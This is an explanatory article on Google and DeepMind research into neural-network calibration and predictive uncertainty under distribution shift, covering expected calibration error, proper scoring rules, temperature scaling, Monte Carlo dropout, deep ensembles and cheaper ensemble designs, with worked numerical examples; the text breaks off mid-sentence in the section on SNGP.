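# Google research on predictive uncertainty and underspecification under distribution shift

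## Distribution shift, calibrated confidence and how both are measured

A neural network classifier takes an input, such as a photograph, and assigns a probability to each possible answer, such as 0.92 for "dog" and 0.05 for "wolf". Engineers train the network by adjusting its parameters on labelled examples, called the training data. *Predictive uncertainty* is the degree of doubt about the answer that the probabilities indicate. It matters when people act on the output, because they may double-check a wrong answer with a probability of 0.55 but will probably accept one with a probability of 0.99. Between 2016 and 2022, researchers at Google Research (which then included the Google Brain team) and DeepMind studied whether these probabilities remain trustworthy on data unlike the training data, and whether a good test score is enough reason to trust a network on such data.

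The usual check is the *held-out test*. Engineers set some labelled examples aside, keep them out of training, and count the finished network's mistakes on them. Write $P$ for the distribution from which both the training and the test examples come at random (textbooks call such a test "i.i.d.", for independent and identically distributed). The network $f$ has some true error rate on $P$,

$$R_P(f) = \Pr_{(x,y)\sim P}\,[f(x)\neq y],$$

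and the share of mistakes on $n$ held-out examples estimates it with a standard error of $\sqrt{R_P(1-R_P)/n}$. For a network that errs 5% of the time and a test of 10,000 examples, that is about 0.2 percentage points, which is plenty for most purposes.

A deployed network, however, meets inputs from some other distribution $Q$. The difference between $P$ and $Q$ is a *distribution shift*. *Can You Trust Your Model's Uncertainty?* (Ovadia, Nado and colleagues, 2019) gives the simple example of online services, where the data change with the time of day, the season and what is popular. The error rate that matters after deployment is $R_Q(f)$, but a larger held-out test set from $P$ only gives a more precise estimate of the error rate on $P$. The two error rates may well move together in practice, but this has to be shown by experiment, because the held-out test covers only $P$.

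Many of the same people worked on this research. In 2016, Balaji Lakshminarayanan, Alexander Pritzel and Charles Blundell at DeepMind proposed deep ensembles, which average the probabilities from several networks trained separately from different random starts. Lakshminarayanan later worked with Ovadia and others at Google Research on the 2019 benchmark, which compared ensembles with rival methods as the data moved away from the training data. D. Sculley, another benchmark author, also co-wrote *Underspecification Presents Challenges for Credibility in Modern Machine Learning* (2020) with first author Alexander D'Amour and 38 others. That paper, which the *Journal of Machine Learning Research* published in 2022, is about training procedures that can return many different models with equally good test scores. Google merged Google Brain and DeepMind into Google DeepMind in 2023.

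### Shifted inputs and out-of-distribution inputs

A *shifted input* belongs to a class that the network learned but comes under changed conditions. For a network trained on CIFAR-10, a collection of small images in ten classes such as trucks and frogs, a blurred picture of a truck is a shifted input. An *out-of-distribution input* belongs to none of the classes. If the same network is given a picture from SVHN, a collection of photographed house numbers, every answer it can give is wrong. Ovadia and colleagues used blurred CIFAR-10 images and SVHN images for this network, and for a network trained on handwritten digits they used rotated digits and a set of letters called Not-MNIST.

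The distinction decides what an evaluator can measure. A blurred truck still has a right answer, so one can count mistakes and compare the count with the network's confidence. A house number has no right answer among the ten classes, and all that remains to check is whether the probabilities spread out. The standard measure of spread is *entropy*,

$$H(p) = -\sum_{k=1}^{K} p_k \log p_k ,$$

where $p_k$ is the probability of class $k$ out of $K$. With ten classes and natural logarithms it is 0 when one class has all the probability and about 2.30 when every class has 0.1. A network that puts 0.9 on one class and shares the rest equally comes to about 0.54. On house numbers one would like to see values near the top of that range. On blurred trucks nobody expects accuracy to hold up, but one would like confidence to fall by as much as accuracy does.

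A model can spread its probability over several classes for two reasons. *Aleatoric* uncertainty comes from ambiguity in the input, such as a smudged digit that could be a 4 or a 9, and more training data will not resolve it. More data can reduce *epistemic* uncertainty, which arises when the training data is too limited to determine the right parameters. Distribution shift mainly raises epistemic uncertainty, but heavy blur raises both kinds because it destroys information that training cannot recover.

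A single list of probabilities does not distinguish randomness in the outcome from ignorance about it. A model may assign 0.5 to each of two outcomes because the result is as random as a fair coin toss, or because it has no information about which is more likely. In *Calibration through the Lens of Indistinguishability*, a survey of the theory, Gopalan and Hu (2025) point out that a model's measured error is ambiguous in the same way, since a large squared error may mean that the outcomes are random or that they follow a rule too complicated for the model.

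### Test sets that supply the shift

Most experiments on shifted images start from ImageNet, a collection of more than a million photographs in 1,000 classes. Hendrycks and Dietterich (2019), in *Benchmarking Neural Network Robustness to Common Corruptions and Perturbations*, took its validation photographs and damaged them by algorithm in 15 ways, drawn from noise, blur, weather and digital faults. Some of the corruptions are fog, frost on the lens, motion blur and heavy JPEG compression. Each comes at five intensities, so the result, ImageNet-C, holds 75 damaged versions of every photograph. CIFAR-10-C applies the same recipe to CIFAR-10. (Ovadia and colleagues used 16 corruption types, hence 80 versions.)

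Hendrycks and Dietterich asked researchers not to train on the corruptions. If a network had trained on fog, for example, its score would overstate how well it copes with anything new. They supplied four extra corruptions for tuning, including speckle noise and rain-like spatter.

Their results show why accuracy on clean images is a poor summary. AlexNet, from 2012, misclassified 43.5% of clean ImageNet photographs, while the later and much deeper ResNet-50 misclassified 23.9%. On damaged photographs, ResNet-50's errors averaged 76.7% of AlexNet's, but the *increase* in its errors from clean to damaged images was 105% of AlexNet's increase. ResNet-50 did better on damaged images because it was more accurate in general, not because the damage affected it less.

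ImageNet-C is useful because it corrupts the same photographs at increasing intensity, so any change in the results must come from the corruption. But it is artificial and incomplete. *Are Adversarial Robustness and Common Perturbation Robustness Independent Attributes?* (2019) notes that it has no occlusions, translations or rotations.

Barbu, Mayo and colleagues built *ObjectNet*, presented at NeurIPS in 2019, by paying crowdworkers to photograph objects in their own homes. The instructions randomised the background, the object's rotation and the camera's viewpoint, so a chair may lie on its side on a bed instead of standing upright in a room, as it usually does in ImageNet. The set has 50,000 images in 313 classes, of which 113 overlap with ImageNet. It deliberately has no training set, and its terms of use forbid adjusting any model's parameters on the images. On the shared classes, networks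 trained on ImageNet showed a 40–45% drop in performance. Because the images are real photographs rather than processed ones, the drop is more persuasive as a forecast of performance after deployment. However, they are different photographs taken by different people, so one cannot vary a single condition and measure its effect, as one can with ImageNet-C.

### Confidence and calibration

A network's *confidence* in a prediction is the probability it gives to the class it picks, which is the largest on its list. *Calibration* is agreement between confidence and how often the network is right. Guo, Pleiss and colleagues (2017), in *On Calibration of Modern Neural Networks*, put it with a count: of 100 predictions at confidence 0.8, 80 should be correct. Formally, with $\hat Y$ the predicted class, $\hat P$ the confidence and $Y$ the true class, perfect calibration means

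$$\Pr(\hat Y = Y \mid \hat P = p) = p \quad \text{for every } p \in [0,1].$$

The probability on the left depends on which distribution the examples come from, so a network can satisfy the equation on $P$ and violate it badly on $Q$.

Calibration is useful because it lets people act on a prediction without knowing how the model works. Gopalan and Hu give the example of deciding whether to carry an umbrella, where carrying one on a dry day is a loss of 0.1 and getting caught without one is a loss of 0.9. When the chance of rain is $p$, the average loss is $0.1(1-p)$ with an umbrella and $0.9p$ without, so carrying one is no worse whenever $p$ is at least 0.1. Following this rule is the best way to use a calibrated forecast alone, even if a better forecaster exists. The rule can be wrong if the forecast is miscalibrated, and the user cannot tell that from the forecast.

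An important limit of calibration is that it describes only averages over a population. In the same survey's medical example, a predictor of disease risk can be well calibrated over all patients but wrong for those with a particular medical history. If those patients are few, the errors barely affect the overall calibration figure.

To put a number on miscalibration, Guo and colleagues and most researchers since have used the *expected calibration error* (ECE). Sort the $n$ predictions by confidence into $M$ bins, commonly 15 of equal width. For each bin $B_m$ take the share of correct predictions, $\mathrm{acc}(B_m)$, and the mean confidence, $\mathrm{conf}(B_m)$, and average the gaps, weighting each bin by its size:

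$$\mathrm{ECE}=\sum_{m=1}^{M}\frac{|B_m|}{n}\,\bigl|\mathrm{acc}(B_m)-\mathrm{conf}(B_m)\bigr|.$$

Suppose a network makes 1,000 predictions on clear photographs, 600 at confidence 0.95 and 400 at 0.70. The photographs are then blurred, and the network returns the same confidences.

| Confidence | Predictions | Right on clear images | Right on blurred images |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.95 | 600 | 570 (95%) | 420 (70%) |
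| 0.70 | 400 | 280 (70%) | 180 (45%) |

On the clear images, confidence matches accuracy in both bins, so ECE is 0. On the blurred images, accuracy is 0.25 below confidence in each bin, so ECE is $0.6 \times 0.25 + 0.4 \times 0.25 = 0.25$. Overall accuracy falls from 85% to 60%, while average confidence stays at 85%.

### Abstaining below a threshold

Calibrated confidence is useful partly because it lets a system *abstain*. Guo and colleagues give the examples of a diagnostic network that hands a case to a doctor when its confidence is low, and a self-driving car that relies more on its other sensors when the camera network has low confidence. The designer picks a threshold, and the system acts on its own only when its confidence exceeds it.

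With the threshold at 0.9 in the example, the system decides 600 cases on clear images and gets 30 wrong, an error rate of 5%, as expected from the confidence of 0.95. The other 400 go to a person, including 120 that the network would have got wrong. On blurred images the system still decides 600 cases but gets 180 wrong, or 30%. It also still sends 400 to a person, so the person's workload stays the same even though the system makes more errors. Whoever chose 0.9 to keep errors near 5% will learn of the increase only by checking the answers.

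If the confidences had fallen with accuracy, to 0.70 and 0.45, every case would have been below the threshold and gone to a person. This is the correct outcome for a designer who can tolerate at most 5% errors and has no subset of cases that meets that standard.

The confidences on the blurred images are still informative, because the cases above the threshold are right more often than those below it (70% against 45%). They order the cases correctly, but their values are miscalibrated. ECE alone does not show this ordering, and an evaluation that reported only the ordering would miss the 180 errors.

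### Perfectly calibrated and useless

ECE also doesn't measure whether a model can distinguish one case from another. A model that ignores its input and always returns the class frequencies in the data is perfectly calibrated. In a town where it rains on 30% of days, it forecasts a 30% chance of rain every day, which matches how often it rains but doesn't help anyone decide whether to take an umbrella on a given day. In a ten-class problem with equally common classes, it gives every class a probability of 0.1, is right a tenth of the time whichever class it picks, and has an ECE of 0. Its confidence also can't be used to choose which cases to abstain on, because every case has the same confidence and any threshold keeps all of them or none.

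Ovadia and colleagues raise this case, as do Gopalan and Hu, and it is the main reason to report other measures alongside ECE. The usual choices are *proper scoring rules*, which give the best expected score when the forecaster reports the true probabilities.

The older of the two in common use comes from weather forecasting. Glenn Brier of the US Weather Bureau introduced it in *Verification of Forecasts Expressed in Terms of Probability* (1950). The *Brier score* is the squared error of the predicted probabilities against the true answer, averaged over examples:

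$$\mathrm{BS}=\frac{1}{K}\sum_{k=1}^{K}\bigl(p_k-\mathbb{1}[y=k]\bigr)^2 ,$$

where $\mathbb{1}[y=k]$ is 1 for the true class and 0 for the others. Lower is better. Ovadia and colleagues divide by the number of classes $K$, as here, and some authors do not, so Brier scores from different papers need a check before anyone compares them. It is easy to see that the score is proper when there are two outcomes. If an event happens with probability $r$ and the forecast is $q$, the expected squared error is

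$$r(1-q)^2+(1-r)q^2 = r(1-r)+(q-r)^2,$$

which is smallest at $q=r$.

The *negative log-likelihood* (NLL) of an example is $-\log p_y$, where $p_y$ is the probability that the network gave to the true class. It is averaged (or summed) over examples, and most classifiers are trained to minimise it.

The Brier score breaks into parts, and the parts make the blurred-image example clearer. For simplicity, score each confidence against 1 if the prediction was right and 0 if it was wrong. Then

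$$\mathrm{BS} = \text{uncertainty} - \text{resolution} + \text{reliability}.$$

The uncertainty term equals $a(1-a)$, where $a$ is the overall share of right answers. Resolution measures how far accuracy in each confidence group differs from $a$. Reliability is the average squared gap between confidence and accuracy, so lower is better, despite the name.

| | Uncertainty | Resolution | Reliability | Brier score |
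|---|---|---|---|---|
| Clear images | 0.1275 | 0.015 | 0 | 0.1125 |
| Blurred images | 0.24 | 0.015 | 0.0625 | 0.2875 |
| Clear images, always 0.85 | 0.1275 | 0 | 0 | 0.1275 |

Blurring worsens accuracy and reliability but leaves resolution unchanged, so the confidences sort the cases just as well as before. The last row shows a network that assigns a confidence of 0.85 to every prediction on the clear images. Its ECE is 0, like the original network's, but its Brier score is worse because it has no resolution.

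Both rules have faults. The Brier score barely penalises errors on rare events. If something happens once in 1,000 cases, a forecast of exactly 0 scores only a millionth worse, on average, than the correct forecast of 0.001, yet for a rare disease that difference could be what matters most. NLL is dominated by its worst cases. A single example whose labelled class got a probability of 0.0001, which could be just a mislabelled image, adds about 9.2, as much as 87 correct predictions at 0.9 combined.

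NLL also plausibly explains how networks become overconfident. Once a network classifies almost all its training examples correctly, the only way to lower NLL on them further is to push the probabilities closer to 1. Guo and colleagues observed this with a 110-layer network on CIFAR-100, a harder relative of CIFAR-10 with 100 classes. Late in training, the error on test images fell from 29% to 27% while NLL on the same images got worse, which means the network's probabilities were deteriorating.

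### How far to trust a calibration figure

ECE is hard to estimate, and much of the criticism of it has come from Google. *Measuring Calibration in Deep Learning* (Nixon, Dusenberry and colleagues, 2019) lists several problems. Errors in opposite directions cancel within a bin. If a network correctly classifies all its cats and 70% of an equal number of dogs, all with confidence 0.85, the bin's calibration error is zero. ECE also considers only the top class, although a physician may care a great deal about the second most likely disease. Since networks are usually very confident, one or two bins near 1 determine most of the score.

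Their test of histogram binning, which replaces each confidence with the accuracy observed in its bin on separate data, shows how much this can matter. On ImageNet, it cut ECE by 78%, from 0.067 to 0.015, but cut the error computed class by class by only 19%, from 0.224 to 0.181. ECE overstates the improvement because histogram binning adjusts almost the same quantity that ECE measures. *An Empirical Analysis of Calibration and Selective Prediction* (2026) also found differences between classes in clinical classifiers. Calibration error was substantially higher on patients who had a condition than on those who did not, whatever the number of bins, and the aggregate ECE obscured the difference.

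Binning itself introduces error. Gopalan and Hu give an extreme case with two equally common inputs, one always labelled 0 and the other always labelled 1. A model that returns 0.5 for both is perfectly calibrated. If its outputs change to 0.499 for the first and 0.501 for the second, the exact calibration error jumps to 0.499, because each output now corresponds to a single input whose label never varies. Binning is meant to smooth out this jump, but whether it does depends on the number of bins. With an odd number of equal-width bins, both outputs fall in the middle bin and the measured error is 0, while with an even number, the boundary at 0.5 separates them and the measured error is again 0.499.

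According to *A Ranking Approach for Measuring Calibration* (2026), no estimator of the squared version of ECE can be guaranteed to approach the true value as data accumulate (that is, be consistent) without some assumptions about the model or the data.

Measured calibration error is also biased in finite samples, and the bias is worst for the best-calibrated models. In *Mitigating Bias in Calibration Error Estimation* (2020), Roelofs, Cain and colleagues at Google Research simulated a perfectly calibrated network a million times with 200 test examples and 15 equal-width bins. The measured error was systematically well above zero, because chance pushes each bin's accuracy a little above or below its confidence and the formula counts both as error. Bins with equal numbers of examples gave less biased estimates than bins of equal width. The bias can also lead to the wrong choice of correction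 method. When they used the usual ECE to choose among three methods for each of ten networks, the choice agreed with their best estimate of the true calibration error only three times, compared with seven for an improved estimator.

The evidence for keeping ECE is better than these faults suggest. Tao, Zhu and colleagues (2023), in *A Benchmark Study on Calibration*, evaluated 117,702 trained networks and found that ECE ranks them much as most other measures do, including NLL and the Brier score. The exceptions were the class-by-class measures. One of these tended to reverse the others' ranking on a reduced version of ImageNet, and the researchers suspect the problem is with that measure rather than ECE. *Rethinking Post-Hoc Calibration in Semantic Segmentation* (2026), on models that label every pixel of an image, found the same ranking of methods with anything from 20 to 50 bins. ECE can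 be more sensitive to the number of bins for language models. *Rescaling confidence* (2026) asked GPT-5.2 to report its confidence on a scale from 0 to 100, and because the answers bunched at a few round values, going from 10 bins to 20 changed ECE by up to about 13% of its value.

Nixon and colleagues had found much weaker agreement. Across ten models per dataset, the average correlation between the rankings produced by different calibration measures was between 0.43 and 0.62 on CIFAR-10, and between 0.11 and 0.35 on MNIST, a set of handwritten digits (1 would be full agreement and 0 none). This is likely because the ten models shared one architecture and probably differed little in calibration, so small differences between the measures could reorder them. Tao and colleagues compared thousands of architectures, which differ more in calibration. If so, a rise in ECE from 0 to 0.25 under blur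 can be trusted, but a gap of 0.01 between two methods on a small test set needs to be confirmed with another measure. *Revisiting the Calibration of Modern Neural Networks* (2021) checks its ImageNet-C comparisons this way, repeating them with NLL and the Brier score.

Choosing a network by its calibration on a convenient dataset is riskier than any of these choices of measure. When Tao and colleagues ranked the same architectures by ECE on CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100, the two rankings were only weakly correlated. The rankings on CIFAR-10 and the reduced ImageNet were uncorrelated, and among the 1,000 most accurate architectures the correlation was negative. In those comparisons, each architecture was trained and tested on the same kind of data.

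## Methods that estimate a network's uncertainty

The last layer of a classifier produces one unrestricted number for each class, called a *logit*. The *softmax* function turns the logits $z_1,\dots,z_K$ into probabilities by exponentiating each one and dividing by the total:

$$p_k=\frac{e^{z_k}}{\sum_{j=1}^{K}e^{z_j}}.$$

Softmax converts logits of 4, 1 and 0 for "cat", "dog" and "fox" into probabilities of 0.936, 0.047 and 0.017. The probabilities always add up to 1, whether or not the training data contained anything like the input. Gal and Ghahramani (2015) illustrate the problem in *Dropout as a Bayesian Approximation* with a sketch of a two-class task. The fitted function keeps rising beyond the range of the training data, so a point far outside that range gets a very large logit and a probability of almost 1.

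### Temperature scaling

The cheapest correction is *temperature scaling*, which divides all the logits by one positive number $T$ before the softmax:

$$p_k=\frac{e^{z_k/T}}{\sum_{j}e^{z_j/T}}.$$

Engineers train the network as usual, freeze its parameters, and choose the $T$ that gives the lowest negative log-likelihood on held-out data. A value above 1 makes the probabilities more even, and as $T$ grows they all approach $1/K$. Dividing all the logits by the same positive number doesn't change which one is largest, so the predicted class and the accuracy stay the same.

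This works very well on data from the original source. Guo and colleagues cut the ECE of a 110-layer network on CIFAR-100 from 16.5% to 1.3%, and that of a 152-layer network on ImageNet from 5.5% to 1.9%. More flexible corrections did no better. One, which fits a whole matrix of weights to the logits, raised the ECE of the CIFAR-100 network to 25.5% because it overfitted the small held-out set. The survey *Classifier Calibration* (2021) explains that a single parameter is hard to overfit but can't repair every pattern of miscalibration.

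Temperature scaling also can't adjust to a new kind of input. In a two-class network, confidence depends only on the gap between the two logits. Suppose the gap is 3.5 for a familiar picture of a cat (confidence 0.97) and 4.6 for a strange picture (0.99). With $T=1.5$ the confidences become 0.91 and 0.96, so the network is still more confident about the strange picture. Lowering that confidence to 0.55 would take a $T$ of 23, which would also lower the confidence for the familiar cat to 0.54. The method uses only the logits, and the held-out data used to set $T$ contained no strange pictures. Guo and colleagues state that the method assumes the training, validation and test data all come from the same distribution.

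### Averaging over parameters

The remaining methods use more than one setting of the parameters, because the training data rarely determine a single right one. In Bayesian statistics, the ideal prediction averages over every possible setting $w$, weighted by its probability given the training data $\mathcal D$:

$$p(y\mid x,\mathcal D)=\int p(y\mid x,w)\,p(w\mid\mathcal D)\,dw .$$

This is *Bayesian model averaging*. The weighting $p(w\mid\mathcal D)$, called the posterior, is proportional to $p(\mathcal D\mid w)\,p(w)$. The first factor measures how well the setting fits the data, and the second, called the prior, is how plausible the setting was before seeing the data. Settings that make the same predictions on the training examples may make different ones on an unfamiliar input, and then the average spreads its probability over several classes.

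Nobody can compute this integral for a network of practical size, since it runs over as many dimensions as the network has parameters, and the posterior has no manageable formula. Practical methods replace the posterior with some simpler distribution $q$ and the integral with an average over $k$ draws from it:

$$p(y\mid x,\mathcal D)\approx\frac1k\sum_{i=1}^{k}p(y\mid x,w_i),\qquad w_i\sim q .$$

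An ordinary network is the extreme case where $q$ assigns all probability to the one trained setting of the weights $w$. Temperature scaling keeps that setting and adjusts only $p(y\mid x,w)$.

**Monte Carlo dropout** uses dropout, a common training technique that sets a random selection of a network's internal units to zero at each training step to reduce overfitting. Engineers normally switch dropout off after training and rescale the weights to compensate. Monte Carlo dropout leaves it on, runs the same input through the network $k$ times with a fresh random selection of zeros each time, and averages the $k$ lists of probabilities.

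Zeroing a unit has the same effect as zeroing a column of a weight matrix, so each pass uses a different $w_i$. Gal and Ghahramani proved that ordinary dropout training approximately minimises the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence between this $q$ and the posterior of a Bayesian model called a deep Gaussian process. KL divergence measures how far one distribution is from another. Any network already trained with dropout can therefore provide uncertainty estimates without retraining. They trained one on about 200 measurements of carbon dioxide at Mauna Loa in Hawaii, then used it to predict far beyond the training range. The prediction made no sense with or without the extra passes, but the passes gave widely different results, a sign that the prediction was unreliable.

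**Stochastic variational inference** (SVI) learns $q$ directly. In the version that Blundell, Cornebise and colleagues (2015) proposed in *Weight Uncertainty in Neural Networks*, each weight has a mean $\mu$ and a standard deviation $\sigma$ instead of a fixed value. Each training step draws random noise $\varepsilon$ from a standard normal distribution, sets the weight to $w=\mu+\sigma\varepsilon$, computes the loss, and adjusts both $\mu$ and $\sigma$ to reduce it. The loss is

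$$\mathrm{KL}\bigl[q(w)\,\|\,p(w)\bigr]-\mathbb E_{q}\bigl[\log p(\mathcal D\mid w)\bigr].$$

The first term penalises moving away from the prior, and the second rewards fitting the data. Training shrinks a weight's $\sigma$ if changing that weight would worsen the fit; otherwise the prior keeps $\sigma$ large. To predict, the system draws $k$ complete sets of weights and averages their outputs.

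The usual choice of $q$ is crude because it treats all the weights as independent and centres them on one solution. SVI is also hard to train. For their CIFAR-10 network, Ovadia and colleagues made only one layer in each block random, removed a standard normalisation step and tuned the starting values carefully. They report no SVI results for ImageNet.

Both methods have *last-layer* versions, in which only the last layer's weights (or its inputs, for dropout) vary at random, so the system runs the hidden layers once and repeats only the last step. *Improved uncertainty quantification for neural networks with Bayesian last layer* (2023) explains that, for networks that predict a numerical quantity, the posterior over the last layer has an exact formula, whereas a posterior over all the weights requires an approximation such as SVI. But if the hidden layers turn a strange picture into the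 same internal numbers as a familiar cat, every draw of the last layer gets the same input for both, and the confidence will be just as high for the strange picture.

### Deep ensembles

The method that Lakshminarayanan, Pritzel and Blundell (2016) proposed in *Simple and Scalable Predictive Uncertainty Estimation using Deep Ensembles* needs very little new machinery. One trains $M$ networks of the same design on the same data, each from different random starting weights and with the examples in a different random order, and averages their probabilities:

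$$p(y\mid x)=\frac1M\sum_{m=1}^{M}p_{\theta_m}(y\mid x),$$

where $\theta_m$ are the parameters of network $m$. The recommended default is $M=5$. The loss should be a proper scoring rule, which the usual negative log-likelihood already is. An optional extra is *adversarial training*, which adds copies of the training examples altered slightly in the direction that raises the loss, to make predictions smoother around the data.

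Older ensemble methods often trained each member on its own random resample of the data. Such a resample contains only about 63% of the distinct examples, and resampling made the results worse in these experiments. Random initial weights and shuffling of the data produced enough variety among the members without it.

The paper calls the method non-Bayesian because it has no prior over the network's weights and doesn't try to compute a posterior. The researchers contrasted it with Bayesian averaging, which assumes that one of the possible parameter settings is true and uses probabilities to represent uncertainty about which one. With enough data, the posterior concentrates on a single setting. An ensemble combines its members permanently, and the combination may represent something that no single member can, which is useful when none of the settings is true. The researchers also doubted the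 Bayesian interpretation of dropout. A real posterior has to depend on the training data, but engineers often fix the dropout rate without reference to the data, so the researchers found it more natural to regard dropout as an ensemble whose members share parameters.

*Bayesian Deep Learning and a Probabilistic Perspective of Generalization* (2020) rejects the description of deep ensembles as non-Bayesian. The members of a deep ensemble share one architecture, so, like a Bayesian posterior, they would collapse to one solution if the data determined the parameters completely. When the data don't, each member can settle in a different region of good solutions, and together they may approximate the Bayesian integral better than SVI or dropout, which earlier comparisons had used to represent Bayesian methods. *The Case for Bayesian Deep Learning* (2020) makes the same argument.

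This seems right as a description of what an ensemble can approximate, but the method doesn't ensure that five trained networks are a representative sample of the posterior, or that equal weights are correct. The 2016 paper states explicitly that even exact Bayesian averaging comes with no guarantee under distribution shift. For someone deciding whether to trust the output, that matters more than whether the ensemble is called Bayesian.

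### The 2016 experiments

For problems with numerical answers, each network outputs a mean $\mu_m$ and a variance $\sigma_m^2$ instead of a list of probabilities. The variance of the ensemble's prediction is then

$$\sigma_*^2=\frac1M\sum_m\sigma_m^2+\frac1M\sum_m(\mu_m-\mu_*)^2,$$

where $\mu_*$ is the average of the means. The first part is the noise that the networks expect on average and the second is their disagreement.

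Lakshminarayanan and colleagues compared ensembles of five small networks with the published results of Monte Carlo dropout on ten standard datasets. The ensembles had a lower average negative log-likelihood on eight of the ten, though some of those differences were well within the error bars. But their root-mean-square error was higher than dropout's on eight of the ten. On the yacht dataset, for example, the ensemble had a root-mean-square error of 1.58 against dropout's 1.11, but a negative log-likelihood of 1.18 against 1.55. The researchers attribute this to their training objective, which rewards good probabilities rather than small errors.

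In a supplementary comparison, the good scores came mainly from training networks to predict their own variance, rather than from averaging. On a dataset about the energy efficiency of buildings, five networks trained only to minimise squared error, with uncertainty measured only by their disagreement, had a negative log-likelihood of 9.54 (lower is better). A single network that learned its own variance reached 1.61, and five of these reached 1.38. Disagreement alone can badly understate uncertainty. On a dataset for predicting the release year of songs, ranges based on disagreement were meant to contain 80% of the true answers but contained only about 20%.

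For classification, the largest test was on ImageNet:

| Networks averaged | Error | Negative log-likelihood |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 22.2% | 0.959 |
| 2 | 20.5% | 0.867 |
| 5 | 19.1% | 0.809 |
| 10 | 18.7% | 0.789 |

Five networks gave about 88% of the improvement that ten gave. The researchers lacked the computing power to run any rival method on ImageNet, so these figures show the effect of averaging but not how ensembles compare with dropout at that scale.

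"Simple and Scalable Predictive Uncertainty Estimation using Deep Ensembles" compares ensembles with Monte Carlo dropout on out-of-distribution inputs. After training on MNIST digits, both methods gave low-entropy predictions for new digits, as they should. On the letters of Not-MNIST, entropy rose much faster with the number of networks in the ensemble than with the number of dropout passes, and dropout still produced near-certain predictions for some of the letters. Training on house numbers and testing on CIFAR-10 objects gave the same pattern. When the test set mixed digits and letters, the ensembles' high-confidence predictions were correct much more often than dropout's. Adversarial training helped on MNIST but made less difference on house numbers as the ensemble grew, and the paper concludes that it is not strictly necessary.

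None of these tests used shifted inputs. Ovadia and colleagues filled that gap in 2019, with ensembles coming out best on most measures.

### When disagreement raises an alarm

This example shows how averaging produces the warning and when it fails to. Three networks estimate the probability that a picture shows a cat. With two possible answers, the maximum entropy is 0.693.

| Picture | Three networks | Average | Entropy of the average | Average of the three entropies |
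|---|---|---|---|---|
| Familiar | 0.97, 0.95, 0.96 | 0.960 | 0.168 | 0.167 |
| Strange | 0.99, 0.60, 0.05 | 0.547 | 0.689 | 0.309 |

The first network alone gives its predicted class a higher probability for the strange picture than for the familiar one. The networks' average prediction for the strange picture is close to 50/50, and its entropy is about four times that of the average for the familiar picture.

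The last column helps to explain where the entropy comes from. For the familiar picture, the three networks are each slightly unsure and disagree hardly at all, so the two entropies differ by only 0.001. For the strange picture the difference is 0.380, more than half of the total, and it comes entirely from disagreement. This part roughly corresponds to epistemic uncertainty, the kind that more data could reduce. (Lakshminarayanan and colleagues measure disagreement by adding up the KL divergence of each network's probabilities from the average, which gives the same quantity multiplied by the number of networks.)

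Suppose that all three networks have learned to recognise cats largely by pointed ears and whiskers. A picture of a fox might then get 0.97, 0.95 and 0.96. The average is 0.960 and the entropy 0.168, the same as for a real cat, so no threshold on either figure can separate the two pictures. Adding more networks that rely on the same features would not help.

The 2016 paper gives a real example of this. Among the Not-MNIST letters, the networks agreed most on the letter I, which looks like a handwritten 1. Every network had learned to recognize that digit, and nothing in their training taught them to distinguish the letter from it.

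### What each method costs

Ovadia and colleagues list the arithmetic operations and storage that each method they compared requires. In the table, $m$ is the number of operations or amount of storage for one full network, $d$ is the same quantity for its last layer alone, and $k$ is the number of random draws or ensemble members.

| Method | What replaces the posterior | Compute per prediction | Storage |
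|---|---|---|---|
| Plain softmax | One trained setting | $m$ | $m$ |
| Temperature scaling | One trained setting | $m$ | $m$ |
| Last-layer dropout | Random zeros before the last layer | $m+d(k-1)$ | $m$ |
| Last-layer SVI | Learned spread for last-layer weights | $m+d(k-1)$ | $m+d$ |
| Monte Carlo dropout | Random zeros throughout | $mk$ | $m$ |
| SVI | Learned spread for all weights | $mk$ | $2m$ |
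| Deep ensemble | $k$ separately trained settings | $mk$ | $mk$ |

They give the same compute formulas for training, except that temperature scaling adds a pass over the validation data. These formulas overstate the training compute for dropout and SVI, whose training steps as originally described need only one random draw each, so $k$ can be 1 during training. An ensemble does need $k$ complete training runs, although they can run in parallel on separate machines.

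ResNet28-10, an image network often used on CIFAR-10, has 36.5 million parameters and needs about 10.6 billion operations per image, according to *Training independent subnetworks for robust prediction* (Havasi, Jenatton and colleagues, 2020). An ensemble of five would store 182 million parameters and need 53 billion operations. Monte Carlo dropout with five passes would need as many operations but store only the original 36.5 million parameters. With the 128 passes that Ovadia and colleagues used for their image networks, dropout would need about 1.35 trillion operations per image, though they found that returns diminish after about five. Storing five copies is manageable for an image network but may be impossible for a model that barely fits in memory.

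### Cheaper designs from Google

Three designs from Google researchers and their collaborators try to get the benefits of an ensemble without its costs. In *BatchEnsemble* (2020), Wen, Tran and Ba let all members share one weight matrix $W$ in each layer, and give member $i$ only two short vectors of its own, $r_i$ and $s_i$. The member's weights are

$$\overline W_i=W\circ(r_i s_i^{\top}),$$

where $\circ$ multiplies entry by entry. In other words, the member scales each row of the shared matrix by an entry of $r_i$ and each column by an entry of $s_i$. A layer with 512 inputs and 512 outputs has 262,144 shared weights, and each member adds just 1,024 numbers.

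A computer doesn't have to build the separate matrices, because multiplying the layer's input by $r_i$ and its output by $s_i$ gives the same result. It can therefore process all members together as one larger batch. Wen and colleagues report that an ensemble of four members made predictions three times as fast as an ordinary ensemble and used a third of the memory, with competitive accuracy and uncertainty estimates. On a 32-layer network, the four members needed 10% more parameters than a single network, while four separate networks would need 300% more.

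BatchEnsemble still needs a full forward pass's worth of computation for every member. The *multi-input multi-output* (MIMO) design of Havasi and colleagues fits all the members into a single pass. The network takes $M$ images at once and returns $M$ predictions, one for each image. During training the images are unrelated, and each output learns to classify its own image. The other images carry no information about that image's label, so the output learns to ignore them, and the network divides into $M$ nearly separate subnetworks. To classify a new image, the system feeds in $M$ copies of it and averages the $M$ outputs.

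For ResNet28-10, this adds 0.03% to the parameters and 0.01% to the operations. On CIFAR-10, the subnetworks' predictions differed from one another as much as those of separately trained networks. In a simpler design with one input image and several outputs, the outputs were nearly identical on every test image. MIMO works because large networks have spare capacity. The researchers estimate that a network has room for only three or four subnetworks, and each subnetwork's performance slowly declines as more are added.

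The *spectral-normalized neural Gaussian process* (SNGP) uses a single network instead of an ensemble. *Simple and Principled Uncertainty Estimation with Deterministic Deep Learning via Distance Awareness* (2020) introduced it to make that network less certain about inputs far from its training data. SNGP is a last-layer method with a fix for the weakness described above, that the hidden layers may map an unfamiliar input to the same internal values as a familiar one.

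The repair works on networks whose layers compute $h+f(h)$, which adds a learned correction $f(h)$ to the layer's input $h$. Suppose that $f$ never multiplies the distance between two inputs by more than some $c<1$. Then

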